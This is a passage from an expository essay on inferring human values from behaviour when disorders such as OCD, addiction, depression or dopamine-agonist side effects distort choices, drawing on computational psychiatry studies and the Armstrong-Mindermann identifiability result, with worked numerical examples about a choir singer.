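The compulsive dimension included questions about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol addiction, which suggests that these conditions share a weakness in planning. Model-free learning was unrelated to any questionnaire. That points to weaker planning rather than stronger habits, although Gillan and colleagues doubt that this part of the task measures habits that form slowly.

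The effect is smaller than "17 per cent" may suggest. Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, assumed a correlation of about 0.12 when calculating their sample size. At that size, compulsivity would account for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in planning. They also cite a study in which the gap between patients and healthy volunteers seemed to narrow when people received detailed instructions, so some behaviour that looks habitual may be confusion about the rules. Among 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both, *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* found that weaker planning was associated with higher compulsivity scores but not with an OCD diagnosis.

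### When confidence and action disagree

A person may plan poorly because their picture of the world is faulty or because they don't use a good one. Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, tried to separate these possibilities in 24 patients with OCD and 25 healthy volunteers. Particles flew from the centre of a circle to its edge. Before each launch, participants placed a bucket to catch the particle and rated their confidence that they would catch it. The particles landed around one spot, which had a one in eight chance of changing on each trial. A good player moves the bucket a long way after the spot changes and mostly ignores ordinary scatter.

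The patients' confidence was accurate. It fell after a shift and recovered as evidence built up, just as the volunteers' did, and it closely followed that of a near-ideal statistical learner. But they made little use of this knowledge when they moved the bucket. On average, patients moved it 52 per cent of the way towards the last particle, compared with 31 per cent for the volunteers. Changes in confidence predicted bucket movements less than half as strongly in patients (0.05 against 0.12), and the link was weakest in those with the most severe symptoms. Anyone who inferred the patients' beliefs from their movements alone would have thought them much less certain than they were.

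Later studies have not settled whether this result is reliable. Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, tested 437 people online and again found a weaker link between confidence and action in those who scored higher on the compulsive dimension, but this time those people also had inflated confidence. Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024), in *Consistency within change*, found no relation between OCD symptoms and the strength of the link in 219 members of the British public (correlation −0.004), and the strength of the link in each person was not very stable over three months. Neither study sampled patients, but *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* mentions small patient studies that also failed to find the weakened link.

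Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues (2025), in *The metacognitive paradox of OCD*, found a third pattern using a game with changing rules. The 29 patients were as accurate as 29 healthy volunteers but less confident overall, although their confidence tracked the evidence more closely from trial to trial. Across different studies, then, patients' reported confidence has been normal, too high or too low. Changes in a person's confidence may be better evidence of what they know than its overall level.

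### Why someone might keep washing

If washing is a habit, it is not evidence that the person values washing, or even that they still fear germs. Rival explanations give the person's values a larger role. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026) gives the standard definition of a compulsion, which includes a purpose. The person acts to reduce distress or prevent a dreaded event, but the act is clearly excessive or has no realistic connection with that event. On this view, washing is goal-directed, and the fault lies in the person's beliefs.

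Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, used simulations to test which belief might be at fault. Their simulated cooks could wash their hands, check them or start making dinner for guests, who might fall ill if the hands were dirty. The researchers varied what the cooks believed about the danger, their own eyesight and how well washing works, then compared 5,000 cooks who washed or checked repeatedly with 5,000 who did not. Only the belief about washing clearly separated the groups. On average, the compulsive cooks underestimated a wash's chance of success by 0.37, while the others were nearly right.

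For example, two cooks with dirty hands might each start cooking only when they believe the chance that their hands are still dirty is 5 per cent or less. The first believes that a wash works 95 per cent of the time, so they wash once. The second believes that it works half the time, so they wash five times, as the chance falls to 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and then about 3 per cent. Both care equally about their guests. But a value learner that assumed everyone knows how well soap works could explain the extra washes only by an enormous fear of illness or a liking for washing.

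Some laboratory evidence fits this account. *Motivation and value influences* reports that patients planned poorly when playing to win money but better when trying to avoid losing it. The simulation involved no patients, however, and distrust may be a result of compulsions as well as a cause. Pickenhan and Milton (2024), in *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, review evidence that repeated checking makes people trust their memory less, which could lead them to check again. The fear could also come after the act. Gillan and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients made up reasons for habitual responses, and suggest that someone with a recurrent urge to wash might infer from it that they worry about hygiene. If so, a person asked why they wash might give a sincere but mistaken answer.

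Both systems may also work normally while the wrong one takes control. In "arbitration" models, the brain compares how reliable its model-based (goal-directed) and model-free (habitual) predictions have been and gives more weight to the more reliable system. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, scanned 30 patients and 30 healthy volunteers while they played for coloured coins. Patients relied more on model-free control, which in the model resulted from greater uncertainty in their model-based predictions. Ruan, Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Impairment of arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning in obsessive–compulsive disorder*, found that 30 patients tended to use model-free control even when only one colour of coin counted and planning would have earned them more. They earned about 9 coins a trial, against 11 to 12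 in the comparison groups. All of these patients were on medication, which may have affected how they played. If arbitration is at fault, the person's goals are intact but guide behaviour only some of the time. What they do in calm, predictable conditions should then be better evidence of their values than what they do under uncertainty.

*OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* (Geana, Boisseau and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that people with OCD can settle small questions but cannot use the answers to settle larger ones. A patient might know that their hands are clean and still be unsure whether they are safe from infection. In the study's archery game, each hidden cannon fired up to 30 targets from around its own position, and the cannons clustered around a hidden spaceship. Players earned a point for each target they hit and a large bonus for hitting the spaceship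 with their last arrow. They could move to the next cannon at any time, which gave up easy points but revealed more about the spaceship.

The 20 patients learned where each cannon was about as well as the healthy volunteers. But the volunteers also worked out where cannons tended to be, so their first shot at each new cannon improved over the game, while the patients' first shots did not improve. The estimated learning rate for the spaceship's position was 0.07 for the patients and 0.19 for the volunteers. The patients also stayed with the first cannon for 28 of its 30 targets on average, compared with about 23 for the volunteers. An observer might have concluded that the patients cared more about small, certain points than about the bonus.

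The study is small, and patients who rarely left early also saw fewer cannons, so they had less evidence about the spaceship. Their final shots were only slightly worse than the volunteers', and the researchers could not tell whether patients had failed to learn the larger pattern or had learned it but not used it. If the proposal is right, a value learner should infer that the person wants to be healthy and treat the fifteenth wash as a failed attempt to feel sure that they are.

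### Wanting and liking

Compulsions in OCD seldom bring pleasure, but drugs usually do at first. In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (1993) argued that explaining addiction by this pleasure conflates two things the brain keeps separate. "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives, and "wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action. A person can want something in this sense without a considered judgement that it is good. Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes dopamine systems over-responsive to drugs and their cues, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades.

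The main evidence comes from animals. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking separately from how hard the animal works. In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) destroyed most of the dopamine cells in rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves but reacted normally when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mice bred to have extra dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than ordinary mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

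There is less evidence from people. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) let five people with a history of heroin use press a lever 3,000 times to earn an injection. Most did so for a dose of morphine so low that they rated its effects no differently from a placebo's, yet they did not keep working for the placebo. The sample is very small, but the result is hard to explain if effort measures expected pleasure. The learning equations have a single term for what a reward is worth, so they cannot represent someone who wants a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

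### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) gives a different account of how wanting might outgrow pleasure. Normally the prediction error, δ, shrinks to zero as a reward becomes familiar, and learning stops. But cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the brain will register every dose as better than expected, however well the person knows what is coming.

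Redish's model follows a sequence of situations over time. Reduced to a single repeated choice, its rule for the prediction error is

δ = the larger of (r − Q + D) and D

where D is the surge in dopamine that the drug causes directly. The table compares an ordinary reward with a drug that gives the same pleasure, taking r = 1, D = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Occasion | Ordinary reward: δ | Ordinary reward: Q afterwards | Drug: δ | Drug: Q afterwards |
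|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 3.125 |

By the third dose the person expects more than the drug's pleasure is worth, so r − Q is negative. Ordinary learning would now lower the expectation, but δ cannot fall below D, so each further dose adds another 0.25. Without this minimum, the drug would only add D to the reward, and Q would level off at 1.5, as it would for any reward of that size. Redish noted that the brain might compensate by becoming less sensitive to dopamine, which would limit the learned value. Even so, a value learner that estimated the drug's worth from the person's choices could put it well above the pleasure the drug gives.

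Animal experiments have contradicted two of the model's predictions. The first concerns blocking. When a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, it should always be a surprise, and blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that it did occur. The second prediction is that the value of a lever that delivers cocaine should keep rising, even if the dose is cut. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that delivered the same large dose and then cut the dose on one. The rats came to prefer the lever that still gave the full dose, so they had learned that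 the other was now worth less.

Some evidence does support the model. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, reported that blocking was missing in the rats that responded most for nicotine, so the model may fit some drugs or some individuals better than others. But if a drug's value rose without limit, the drug should eventually beat any alternative, and it often does not. When Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward*, let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. The strict form of the model is therefore probably wrong about cocaine, though a drug could still distort learning in a way that experience corrects only partly or slowly.

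### Compulsive behaviour caused by Parkinson's drugs

With most addictions, it is hard to tell the drug's effects from what the person was like before. Treatment for Parkinson's disease offers a clearer case. The disease kills dopamine-producing cells, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. After starting these drugs, some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including some with no history of doing so.

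Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these four problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Across the whole sample, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem and 5.7 per cent bought things compulsively. These figures come from a single assessment, and the risk accumulates over time. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed patients who had no such problem at the start. Within five years, about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment were both associated with greater risk.

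Parkinson's disease alone does not seem to cause impulse control symptoms. Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf (2013), in *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease*, found that newly diagnosed, untreated patients reported them about as often as healthy people. The behaviour also tends to fade when patients stop taking a dopamine agonist or reduce the dose. Mamikonyan, Siderowf and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term follow-up of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed up 15 affected patients after an average of more than two years. The twelve who had stopped their agonist or cut the dose substantially had all improved, and ten of them no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study had no control group, however, and stopping can be difficult. Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010), in *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson disease*,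 found that five of 26 patients who reduced their agonist developed withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and drug craving. All five had behaved compulsively while on the drug.

Voon, Pessiglione and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms underlying dopamine-mediated reward bias in compulsive behaviors*, found that dopamine agonists increased the learning rate for gains in patients with gambling or shopping problems. Such a patient would over-learn from wins, as the choir singer may have over-learned from bad evenings. At any one time, though, most people who take these drugs do not have such a problem, so individual susceptibility matters too.

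The date of the prescription is therefore important evidence for a value learner. If a retired teacher who has never gambled starts betting every night two months after starting a dopamine agonist, the drug is a likely cause, and the bets are poor evidence of a lasting taste for gambling. If the teacher has bet on horses every Saturday for thirty years, the prescription explains much less of the betting.

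### Better evidence than frequency and effort

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Frequent gambling is likely both when someone loves to gamble and when a drug or compulsion drives them to it, so counting more bets does little to separate these explanations. Measuring effort does not help much either, since people and animals can work hard for things they show no sign of enjoying.

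Everyday life sometimes provides something close to a devaluation test. Suppose a man goes back to his front door ten times a night to check the lock, then installs a lock that reports its state to his phone, which makes the trips unnecessary. If he stops going, he probably wanted to know that the door was locked. If he keeps going although he trusts the phone, the checking no longer serves that purpose. If he keeps going because he doubts the phone, the kind of distrust that Rigoux and colleagues simulated explains his checking better than habit does. An assistant should not conclude in any of these cases that he enjoys walking to the door.

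His reported confidence helps distinguish the last two cases. If he says he is sure the door is locked as he gets up to check it, his checking is not good evidence that he believes it is open. But Vaghi and colleagues measured confidence about where a particle would land, which is a belief about the world. A person can report being certain of the facts without saying what they care about, so an assistant would need to ask about that separately.

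Efforts to stop are more direct evidence of what a person values, especially when they involve some sacrifice. People who simply enjoy betting seldom ban themselves from betting sites or hand their bank cards to a relative. Someone who does so probably has a goal that betting frustrates, though they might still enjoy betting, or might be giving in to family pressure. Their efforts don't settle whether the wish to stop is more truly theirs than the wish to bet. If they start betting again a month later, a value learner should not treat the relapse as proof that they never meant to stop, because theories of habit and sensitised wanting, as well as Redish's model, also predict relapse in people who did mean to stop.

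## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from disorder

If a man bans himself from betting sites, it is reasonable to infer that betting frustrates one of his goals. This inference assumes that people who go to such trouble usually do it for something they value. No record of his bets and bans, however long, would establish that assumption.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns R into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, which lists what the person would do in every possible situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will ever do. The observer only has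 to split π into p and R.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Then p(R) = π for every R.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The choir singer's absences and her request to cancel are consistent with her loving singing, hating it or being indifferent to it, depending on the planner. The theorem still applies if an observer asks her, because her answer is also part of her policy. To assign probabilities to her possible reward functions, the observer would first need probabilities for her possible planners, which her behaviour cannot provide. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

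Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what is best for the person. A larger ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", a bonus the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Suppose a singer practises at home before every concert. As long as practice always leads to a concert, she could behave identically whether she values the concert or being ready for it. If the choir cancelled its concerts, she would have a reason to keep practising only if she valued being ready. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, up to a constant. But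 new environments do not help when the planner is unknown, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers every situation.

An assistant that infers values from behaviour alone could serve a person very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

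### Why simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could pick out the right pair of planner and reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards seems contrived and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are among the simplest.

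| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the singer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She values nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does at every moment |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always makes the worst choice |

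For any pair that fits the singer, running p on R gives π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Rawat and Rust describe a close relative of the second pair, in which the reward for each act is the logarithm of how often the person does it. If the singer attends one rehearsal in ten, attending gets −2.3 and staying at home gets −0.1, which fits her behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

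A sensible account of her values would probably take a longer program, because it has to specify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is in this person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that π does not determine these details, but present this step as a conjecture.

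The opposite reward function causes a further problem. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose the singer loves singing and usually acts on that, with lapses when she is depressed. Her behaviour would fit equally well with an account in which she hates singing and usually acts against her own interests, with the same lapses, and the descriptions of the two accounts differ by about two minus signs.

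These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can run a planner, find the largest of several numbers or reverse a sign. The term has no agreed definition, but the requirement is mild because ordinary programming languages can do each of these things in a line or two.

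Two explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But which of two opposite explanations is a few bits shorter depends on details of the language they are written in, so such a small difference is no basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates singing.

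Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if slow programs count as more complex. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated reward functions, fails because each absurd pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures that use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

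### Caring less or choosing more noisily

The same problem arises in psychiatry's standard learning model, where behaviour alone cannot separate low reward sensitivity from noisy choice. Unlike the planners in the table, these are explanations that psychologists seriously propose.

Suppose all expectations start at zero, and write each one as Q = ρq, where q is what the expectation would be if ρ were 1. After a reward r, the learning rule gives

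ρq + ε(ρr − ρq) = ρ[q + ε(r − q)]

The new expectation is again ρ times what it would have been with ρ = 1, and this holds after every trial. The quantity that determines choice in the softmax rule is therefore

β(Q_A − Q_B) = βρ(q_A − q_B)

This is why only the product βρ affects what the person does. Suppose they have learned to expect 0.5 more per unit of ρ from A than from B.

| Person | β | ρ | βρ × 0.5 | Chance of choosing A |
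|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Cares half as much | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Chooses more noisily | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

The last two people have the same probability of every choice on every trial, so a longer experiment would not distinguish them. It does not matter much that expectations start at zero, because an observer who does not know the starting expectations can rescale them along with ρ and get the same choice probabilities.

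A value learner should treat these two people differently. The first now gets half as much from a reward as before, while the second values it as much as ever but acts on that value less reliably, and might welcome a reminder.

### What can break the tie

An experimenter can add something to the task that noise would affect but reward sensitivity would not, such as instructions. In the mouth task that Huys and colleagues analysed, participants were told which key to press for each mouth, and the model gives these instructions their own weight, γ (gamma). General noise would weaken the influence of both instructions and rewards, while low reward sensitivity would weaken only the influence of rewards.

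As a simplification, suppose that γ = 1 and that past rewards favour the rich key by 0.5ρ, whichever mouth appears. Participants learned in roughly this way, on average attaching rewards to the keys and ignoring the mouths.

| Person | Correct when the rich mouth appears | Correct when the lean mouth appears |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2, ρ = 1 | 95% | 73% |
| ρ halved | 92% | 82% |
| β halved | 82% | 62% |

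The person who cares less about the money does better on lean mouths, because the rich key tempts them less, while the noisier person does worse on both lean and rich mouths. This difference distinguishes the two people only if γ has not changed. Someone with half the β and twice the γ would produce the same figures as someone with half the ρ.

How a person's choices change as they learn can help separate reward sensitivity (ρ) from the learning rate, but not from β, because ρ and β both only scale the effect of what the person has learned.

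Using extra task elements and learning curves requires assumptions about how people choose, which further experiments can test. Only interpreting the results requires a view about what counts as evidence of value. For example, concluding that a person with a low ρ values money less assumes that what drives their choices in the task is what they value.

Inferring values from self-reports requires assumptions about how the two are related. Huys and colleagues found that people who reported more anhedonia on questionnaires had lower reward sensitivity. This supports the view that the anhedonic participants cared less about the reward only if people who report little pleasure usually feel little, and if pleasure is a good guide to value.

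Physiology might help too, because different brain chemicals may be involved in different parts of the model. Huys and colleagues mention proposals linking opioids to liking and noradrenaline to noisy choice, so drugs that act on each system might separate ρ from β. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how looking inside a decision-maker can help, using a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Either explains the call, although the two aims are opposites. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it used her cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew what each part of it represented. In a brain, that means deciding which signals represent what a person values and which merely move them to act.

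If the singer returns to rehearsals after treatment for depression, that is some evidence that the illness was keeping her away. But her return does not show whether her choices before or after treatment are the better guide to her values, so an assistant would have to assume one or the other.

### Relying on shared judgements

People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. The singer's friends would not conclude that she hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. They hope developers could build in a few and let a system infer the rest from data.

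A few assumptions that almost everyone would accept rule out the absurd explanations. If people value some things more than others, the first pair in the earlier table fails. If they sometimes make mistakes, the second fails. If they usually do better than chance at getting what they want in calm and familiar situations, the third fails, and so does the explanation that the singer hates singing and thwarts herself.

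But they don't rule out any of the realistic readings of her request. If depression has changed her planner but not her reward function, her nine years in the choir look like good evidence that she still values singing. If it has changed her reward function, that evidence is out of date. People who know her well could disagree about whether her reward function has changed, and the assistant needs to answer that question.

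People also agree less than it first appears about how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change people's judgements of their own values.

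*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online post about value learning, proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person would, at some level, endorse calling it one. This works for a man who wishes he could stop checking his front door. It is less clear how it applies to another of the post's examples, addicts who want to continue but would have chosen never to start. The post also acknowledges that an AI could influence what people endorse through the questions it asks. And a depressed person might sincerely endorse the view that singing never mattered to them, so the proposal still needs a rule about whose endorsement counts, and when.

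Psychiatric judgement is a shared normative assumption with a long record, and it has often been useful. Many people with OCD agree with their doctors that their compulsions are unwanted. When patients with Parkinson's disease began gambling while taking dopamine agonists, doctors who judged it a side effect could lower the dose, and the gambling often faded. But psychiatrists have also agreed on serious mistakes. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

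A value learner built in 1965 on that consensus would have treated a gay man's relationships as errors of his planner and assigned him a reward function he did not have. Watching him for longer would not have corrected this, because it would have counted each further year with the man he loved as another year of symptoms. It could have treated any objection from him as a symptom too. Widely shared assumptions are easy to build in even when they are wrong, so developers should state them openly for the people they affect to challenge, rather than leave a system to absorb them from labelled examples.

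### How much a wrong model matters

Even a good assumption about the planner will be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors a value learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes the softmax rule will still rank every possible way of behaving correctly if its only mistake is the value of β. Any other mistake can make part of the ranking wrong. The learner can still identify the best way of behaving as long as the person chooses the best act more often than any other in every situation. A learner that assumes the person chooses perfectly cannot tolerate any error.

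The ranking guarantee covers someone whose choices are equally noisy all the time, but not someone whose noise varies with their mood. Suppose a rehearsal is always worth 0.5 more to the singer than an evening at home, and β is 4 in good weeks and 1 in bad ones. She chooses the rehearsal 88 per cent of the time in good weeks and 62 per cent in bad ones. A learner that assumed β = 4 throughout would estimate the difference at 0.5 in good weeks and 0.125 in bad ones. In a bad week, it might then replace a rehearsal with something worth only 0.2 more to her than an evening at home. It would still rank rehearsals above evenings at home, because she chooses them more often. If a compulsion or over-learning from bad evenings makes her choose the worse option more often, even the ranking is no longer guaranteed.

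A learner can also be wrong about how far ahead a person looks or how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate show that nearly any natural model of behaviour is sensitive to both mistakes. The simulated cooks who doubted that washing works illustrate the second mistake, because a learner that assumed they trusted soap would misread their extra washes.

These guarantees are all-or-nothing, so they leave open whether a nearly correct model of behaviour would give a nearly correct answer. Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other. They conclude that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

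Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny bias can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their example alters the person's behaviour at exactly the points the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the behavioural model, so improving the model lowers this limit. In their experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

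Skalse and Abate criticise that work's measure of error, its assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, and its log-concavity condition, which is hard to interpret. Roughly, the condition requires that if an act becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it does not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Some anxious behaviour may violate this condition. A singer might stay at home less often the more she cares about a concert, until she cares so much that stage fright keeps her at home. A learner that saw her miss the concert could not tell whether she cared very little or a great deal. Even where the condition holds, the bound offers little reassurance if a disorder has made someone's behaviour very different from the model.

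A learner might try to infer the biases as well as the values. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using people's behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recently showed how much inference depends on such knowledge by studying "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. If an observer knows only that someone learns this way, the person's behaviour generally reveals only their favourite act in each situation. An assistant might learn that rehearsal is the singer's favourite thing to do on Thursdays, but not whether she would rather see a film or stay in if it were cancelled.

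*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from games played by language models. The researchers gave the models personas with intended preferences, then estimated preferences and decision errors together from their choices. This generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models pursued the intended preferences perfectly, and better than keeping those preferences and allowing only for imprecise choice. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, other combinations of preferences and errors would predict the same choices equally well. The researchers could compare their estimates with the preferences they had intended, but there is no such record of the singer's preferences.

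## Inferring values from someone whose learning is biased

Without a record of the choir singer's true preferences, the developer of a value learner has to assume something about how her experiences lead to her choices. Suppose the developer assumes that she learns from every rehearsal, but more from bad evenings than from good ones. The system can then work backwards from her low expectations to how good her evenings are, provided that the assumption is true and the size of the bias is known. If the assumption is false, this calculation will produce errors about someone whose values the system would otherwise have inferred correctly.

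### Where expectations settle

The standard learning rule has a single learning rate, ε. Replace it with two: α₊ for evenings that turn out better than she expected and α₋ for evenings that turn out worse. With probability p an evening is good, which is worth +1 to her, and otherwise it is bad, which is worth −1. Her expectation, Q, lies between these values, so every good evening raises it and every bad one lowers it. The average change per evening is

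pα₊(1 − Q) − (1 − p)α₋(1 + Q)

Her expectation settles, apart from small ups and downs, where this average is zero. Solving for Q gives

Q* = (pα₊ − (1 − p)α₋) / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If the two rates are equal, they cancel and leave Q* = 2p − 1, the true average value of an evening. Someone who learns equally from good and bad evenings therefore ends up with the right expectation on average, whether they learn quickly or slowly.

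Now suppose that 60 per cent of the singer's evenings are good, α₊ = 0.1 and α₋ = 0.3. The average evening is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, but her expectation settles at

Q* = (0.06 − 0.12) / (0.06 + 0.12) = −0.33

She enjoys most rehearsals and yet expects the next one to be unpleasant. If an evening at home is worth 0 to her, she will usually stay there, and a system that took her expectation at face value would conclude that she dislikes the choir. A system that knew her learning rates could rearrange the formula to find the odds of a good evening:

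p / (1 − p) = (α₋ / α₊) × (1 + Q*) / (1 − Q*)

For her this comes to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or three good evenings for every two bad ones. The system correctly infers that 60 per cent of her evenings are good and that the average one is worth +0.2.

### The same correction applied to the wrong person

Another singer in the choir learns equally from good and bad rehearsals, and she dislikes two out of three. Her expectation also settles at −0.33, which matches her average experience.

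| | Singer who over-learns from bad evenings | Singer who learns evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Good evenings | 60% | 33% |
| True average value | +0.2 | −0.33 |
| Settled expectation | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| System's estimate without a correction | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| System's estimate if it assumes α₋ is three times α₊ | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The correction gives the right result for the over-learner, but it wrongly implies that the singer who learns even-handedly enjoys something she dislikes. An assistant that relied on it might keep urging her to attend and treat her refusals as further signs of bias.

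In principle, an assistant could tell the two women apart by how each reacts to a single evening. Suppose the even-handed singer's learning rate is 0.1. A good evening raises both women's expectations from −0.33 to −0.2, while a bad one lowers the even-handed singer's to −0.4 and the over-learner's to −0.53. With β = 4 and an evening at home worth 0, the even-handed singer would attend the next rehearsal after a bad evening 17 per cent of the time, and the over-learner 11 per cent. The assistant would need to know which evenings had been bad, and to see nearly 200 of the choices that followed them, before the evidence favoured one explanation by 20 to 1. Asking the singer after each rehearsal how it went would be much quicker if her answers were reliable, because the over-learner would report good evenings almost twice as often as the even-handed singer.

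Without such evidence, the size of the correction should depend on how common strong over-learners are among people with equally low expectations. If one in ten of these people were like the over-learner and the rest learned evenly, the best single estimate of an evening's value would be −0.28, close to the uncorrected figure.

The learning rates in this example are illustrative, and the imbalance between them is far larger than the average difference between patients and healthy volunteers. Robinson and Chase note that many studies of depression found no heightened learning from punishment. If α₋ were only 10 per cent higher than α₊, the first singer's expectation would settle at +0.15, and it would turn negative only if α₋ were more than 1.5 times α₊. A diagnosis of depression is therefore no reason for a system to apply a correction this large.

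### How staying away preserves a mistake

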